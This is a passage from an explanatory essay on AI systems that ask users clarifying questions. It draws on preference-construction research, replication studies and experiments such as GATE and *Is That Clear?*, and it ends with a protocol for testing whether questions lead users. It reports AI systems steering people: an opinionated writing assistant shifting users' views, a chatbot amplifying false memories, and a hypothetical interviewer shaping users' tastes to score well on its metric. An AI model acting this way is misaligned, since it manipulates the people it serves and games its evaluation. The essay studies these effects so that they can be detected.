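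*Acting reversibly and then checking* reduces the harm from a mistake rather than the effort of answering a question. If the user can undo the result in two minutes, acting at once is the better choice according to the first table. The method should suit many computer tasks, since Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions its agents take through its public interface are irreversible. But that estimate relies on Claude's judgement of each action in isolation, and a few irreversible actions can do great harm, such as deleting the wrong "old one".

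Checking also takes effort, and the user has to notice that something is wrong. In Baumann and colleagues' sessions, users kept only 59% of the code that agents produced, so users or agents had to review and replace a lot of work. Agents rarely signalled uncertainty, and users typically found errors only by inspecting the results. The coffee robot could state its route as it sets off, while the cup is still far from both the laptop and the user. It can turn back from a wrong route at any point before the coffee spills.

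## Testing whether the questions lead the user

A question can change the user's answer, or even what the user wants. Both are *leading effects*. The coffee robot can't detect either effect, because its calculations assume that the user's wishes were settled before the conversation and that each answer reports them with a known error rate.

### Four ways to lead someone

A question can draw attention to a feature the user would have ignored. Its wording can suggest an answer, and the options it offers can affect how the user sees the choice. The user may also defer to the robot because it seems competent.

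| What leads the user | A coffee question with this effect | A more neutral version |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to a feature | "Does distance from the laptop matter?" | "Is there anything I should be careful about on the way?" |
| Wording | "You'd like the cup kept safely away from your laptop, wouldn't you?" | "Does it matter to you how close the cup passes to your laptop, or not?" |
| Options | "Shall I go close by you or round the far edge?" | All three of Tuesday's routes in random order, with "I don't mind" as a fourth answer |
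| Deference | "I think the route close by you is best. Shall I take it?" | "Which route would you like?", with no recommendation before the user answers |

A user who hears only the open question may forget to mention the laptop, as the email participant forgot .edu, so the robot will often need to ask the specific question as well. It can ask the open question first and record what the user mentions unprompted.

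Suggestive wording also spoils the robot's arithmetic. Suppose that 95% of people who care about the laptop say "yes" to the suggestive version, and so do 60% of those who don't care, because agreeing is easy. After a "yes", the probability that the laptop matters should rise from 0.5 to 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.30) = 0.61. A robot that still assumes nine correct answers in ten will put it at 0.90. The question also tells the robot less, with an expected information gain of 0.14 bits instead of 0.53. (The 95% and 60% are illustrative.)

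Language models can write leading questions. In *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires* (2025), a participant complained that adjectives made some statements a model had pre-tested "a little leading". Researchers can also word questions to steer people deliberately. In an experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), people compared paths, and only the question differed between groups. The researchers asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to make people judge the decisions, and "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to make them judge only what happened. Similarly, a robot that asks "Which route is more careful?" is asking about care rather than the user's preference.

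*SparkMe* (2026), which presents an AI interviewer, defines leading questions more strictly, as those that introduce new content, contain a presupposition or evaluate the person's reply. This definition suits an interviewer who wants people's own accounts of their work, but it makes almost any question drawn from a list of candidate features leading. For example, "Does distance from the laptop matter?" is leading if the user hasn't mentioned the laptop.

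### Whether questions uncover wishes or help to form them

Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, argues that people often construct their preferences while answering questions. The user may therefore form a preference about the laptop in response to the model's question, rather than already having one that the question uncovers.

Slovic's main evidence comes from gambling experiments that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran, one of them in a Las Vegas casino. In a typical pair, one bet had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and otherwise lost 24. The other had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and otherwise lost 5. Both were worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. The experimenters then asked for the lowest price at which people would sell each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the other one.

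People seem to focus on the amounts of money when they price a bet, and on the chances of winning when they choose between bets. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding that people's preferences can reverse between the two tasks. They listed 13 possible flaws, including that the experimenters were psychologists, but the reversals persisted in their own careful experiment.

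Something similar happens in choices that don't involve gambling. When people chose between two road-safety programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally good. Judging by those numbers, only 4% would have picked the one that saved more lives. Slovic and his colleagues concluded that the most important feature counts for more when people choose than when they balance one amount against another.

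The form of a question can affect the weights that any system learns. A user may give the laptop a larger weight when choosing between two routes than when the robot asks how many extra seconds they would wait to keep the cup 10 centimetres farther from it. There is no more reason to treat one of these weights as the true one than the other.

However, the reversals disappeared in laboratory markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Morris and colleagues found that people can often report how much weight they give each feature fairly well, though only after making 100 choices. Slovic limits the claim to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgery. Most coffee drinkers know whether they take milk, so a question will uncover that preference. How close a robot should carry a cup to a laptop is an unfamiliar question,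 and many people probably have no answer until the robot asks.

If the interview helps shape what the user wants, the usual measure of success becomes misleading. GATE, for example, scores the model by comparing its predictions with judgements people made after their interview, so an interviewer that talked people into simple, predictable tastes would score well.

### Question order, and effects that fail to replicate

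Schwarz, Strack and Mai reported in 1991 that question order could change people's answers. They asked 100 people how satisfied they were with their relationship and with their life as a whole. The two answers correlated at 0.67 when the relationship question came first and at 0.32 when it came second. They suggested that people who had just thought about their relationship gave it more weight in judging their whole life. *Priming and communication*, an earlier experiment, found that the effect of a question about dating depended on the norms of conversation, which shape what people think the next question means. Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1987), in *The Context Paradox in Attitude Surveys*, investigated when a specific question moves the general answer closer to the specific one and when it moves it further away.

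On this account, a robot that asks "Has anyone ever spilled coffee on your laptop?" before showing its routes would lead the user to give the laptop more weight. But *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated the 1991 experiment with 7,460 people and found a correlation of 0.38 when the relationship question came first and 0.44 when it came second, a small difference in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Among the 470 people who answered these questions before any others, the correlation was 0.41 in both orders.

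Other effects did replicate. People sorting an object into one of two groups followed a rule 64% of the time when asked which group it "belongs to", and 44% when asked which group it was "most similar to". A framing effect, in which people are more willing to travel for a saving on a cheap item than on an expensive one, also replicated, at less than half its original size. An earlier study had found that people give more weight to an option's faults when rejecting one than when picking one, but the replication found a small difference in the opposite direction. Of the 28 effects, 14 replicated clearly. A designer therefore can't rely on well-known findings to tell which questions lead people, and has to test the system's own questions.

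### When a changed mind is a gain

A user may have no view about the laptop until the robot mentions it, and then remember that it holds the only copy of their thesis. The question has changed what they want, but for a reason of their own, and they would be glad of the reminder. Another user may agree to protect the laptop because the word "safely" made the other routes sound dangerous. Both users answer "yes", so the robot cannot distinguish the two cases by that answer alone.

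Li and colleagues asked GATE's participants how much the chatbot had raised aspects of their preferences that they hadn't considered before. Participants did report this, and their ratings were higher in the bread and email tasks, which have trickier cases, than in the article task. The participant who brought up revenge while discussing stolen bread may have been working out a view during the interview.

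Slovic describes two ideas about helping someone form a preference responsibly. He and two colleagues wrote that people who design surveys on the value of the environment should work as architects, building a value that a person can defend, rather than as archaeologists, uncovering one that already exists. The philosopher Douglas MacLean, writing about medical consent, argued that a doctor who explains the options helps to construct the patient's preferences. MacLean thought the doctor should do this consciously but avoid dominating the patient, which takes more conversation than usual.

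Two checks help test whether a question leads the user. The first is to ask different people the question with opposite wordings. If they end up wanting the same thing, the consideration it raised probably changed their minds, but if they end up wanting opposite things, the wording did. The second is to tell the user how the question influenced them and see whether they still want the result. The thesis owner would pass the second check, but the user who reacted to "safely" might not.

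### What GATE's comparison could detect

Li and colleagues checked whether GATE's interviews had shifted people's judgements. For each test case, they compared the share of interviewed people who answered "yes" with the share among people who had written a prompt instead. Their plot showed that the two shares were generally close, and the researchers concluded that the interviews had not shifted people's judgements.

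This is reasonable evidence against a large shift in one direction. If the interviews had made people much more tolerant of theft, most of the points for the bread task would lie on the same side of the line. Smaller shifts on single questions are harder to see because of chance differences between the groups. The typical size of such a difference is the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n₁ + p(1 − p) ÷ n₂)

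Here p is the share of people who say "yes", and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. The last column assumes that p is 0.5, where the error is largest.

| Task | People interviewed | People who wrote prompts | Standard error for one test case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 92 | 30 | 0.105 |
| Bread | 91 | 30 | 0.105 |
| Email | 58 | 26 | 0.118 |

Chance often produces differences of up to about twice the standard error, so a gap of 20 percentage points would be unremarkable on a bread scenario that divides people evenly.

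Even with thousands of participants, changes in opposite directions could cancel out. Suppose the interview persuades 9 of the 91 people in the bread task that stealing for revenge is wrong and persuades another 9 that it is fine. The share who say "yes" would stay the same, although about one person in five would have changed their mind.

The comparison also combined all three kinds of question. Only about a third of the interviewed people saw invented examples, so if those examples alone shifted people's judgements, by 15 points, the combined shift would be about 5 points. The prompt writers had also spent up to five minutes thinking about their own preferences. If any kind of reflection changes people's judgements, both groups would have shifted together.

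Li and colleagues warn that interaction may increase *automation bias*, in which people give too much weight to a machine's predictions. They add that nobody yet knows whether this risk is greater for GATE than for written prompts.

### Experiments in which a model did move people

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set to argue for one side. According to 500 independent judges, the assistant affected the opinions in the posts. It also shifted people's answers in a later survey.

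Their assistant, from an older generation of models, suggested text and asked no questions. The coffee robot's closest equivalent is a row of ready-made replies. A user who taps "Yes, protect my laptop" has accepted the robot's wording of what they want.

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (Chan et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which 200 people watched a video of a crime. Some then answered questions, including five misleading ones, from a survey, a scripted chatbot or a chatbot built on a language model. Those who talked to the language model formed over three times as many false memories as a control group and 1.7 times as many as the survey group. They had the same number of false memories a week later.

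The difference from the survey suggests that a conversation can mislead people more than a list of questions does, perhaps because a chatbot can confirm a wrong answer. These researchers planted their false details deliberately, and they could check people's memories against the video. There is no such record of what a user wants in a laptop, so it is harder to prove that questions influenced that preference.

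Studies of AI interviewers have paid less attention to whether the interviewer leads people. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), respondents rated the AI interviewer's impartiality above the midpoint of the scale. But people can be influenced by a question without noticing, so their ratings can't show that it was neutral. *Can AI interview?* (2026) randomly assigned people to a human or an AI interviewer with identical instructions. This is a better basis for a test, but participants knew which kind of interviewer they had, which may have affected their behaviour. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) lists the effects of interviewers' humour, small talk and affirmation as topics for future research. Affirmation is relevant here because a robot that replies "Good choice!" to only some answers could teach the user which ones to give.

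### Deferring after the questions are over

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as buying earbuds, choosing a flat or having a smart lock installed. Half answered two clarifying questions before seeing the assistant's reply, and the other half saw a reply straight away.

Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a preference that the user had not yet stated. For example, the lock had to be installed within a week, but the user could fit it or have someone else do it. Every participant received one correct reply and two that each broke one requirement. A faulty reply could arrange the professional installation the user had asked for, but after the deadline.

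People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. But they spent less time checking the replies, wrote fewer follow-up requests and more often accepted replies unchanged, including the faulty ones. They were also more likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision that a question had covered than in the part that no question had. Their general trust in the assistant didn't change, so a trust questionnaire would not have revealed the problem.

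This result concerns how carefully people checked the reply, not the preferences they expressed. Because the assistant followed the preferences people had just given, the study can't fully separate the effect of answering questions from that of getting a better-fitting reply. A third group that received equally well-fitted replies without being asked questions would help separate the two. The researchers also chose mistakes that people could find by rereading the instructions. In their pilot, 6 of 21 people noticed a broken requirement, but only one noticed a factual error.

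A user who has just answered a question about the laptop may wrongly assume that the coffee robot has also remembered the papers.

### How to check a system

A developer can test for all four effects by asking people to accept or reject planned coffee routes under different conditions and comparing their decisions.

1. Assign people to groups at random. One group answers no questions and spends the same time on an unrelated task.
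2. Give the other groups the robot's questions in different wordings, and shuffle the order of the questions and options for each person.
3. Have everyone judge the same routes before and after, and count how many people change their minds in each direction.
4. Ask them to judge the routes again a week later, without showing them the conversation.
5. Include some routes that respect the answers people gave but break something else they asked for, and count how often people accept them.

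These illustrative results are for one route that passes close to the laptop:

| Group | Rejected it before | Rejected it after | Changed their minds | Still differed from their first judgement a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Neutral wording | 50% | 50% | 24% | 21% |
| Suggestive wording | 50% | 62% | 26% | 12% |

The first row shows how often people change their answers for no particular reason. The neutral question changed the answers of about a further 14% of people, equally in both directions, so a comparison like GATE's would miss this effect. The suggestive wording moved people mainly towards rejecting the route, and most of that effect had faded after a week.

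A retest is useful because people change their preferences while making decisions, as Simon and colleagues (2008) note. But a lasting effect isn't necessarily an improvement, since the false memories in Chan and colleagues' study also lasted a week. The developer should therefore tell the people who changed their minds which question may have influenced them and ask whether they still want the new result.

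Judging the routes beforehand can influence people, because it makes them think about laptops and gives them an earlier answer they may try to stay consistent with. The developer can have half of each group skip the first round and see whether their later judgements differ from the other half's.

The test also needs about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point shift on a route that half of them would reject, at the usual 5% significance level. GATE had about that many people in all its groups combined. If everyone also judges the route beforehand, and 10% of people change their minds without an interview and 20% with one, about 230 per group are enough. Combining the results for several routes reduces the number further, but can hide a shift that affects only one of them.
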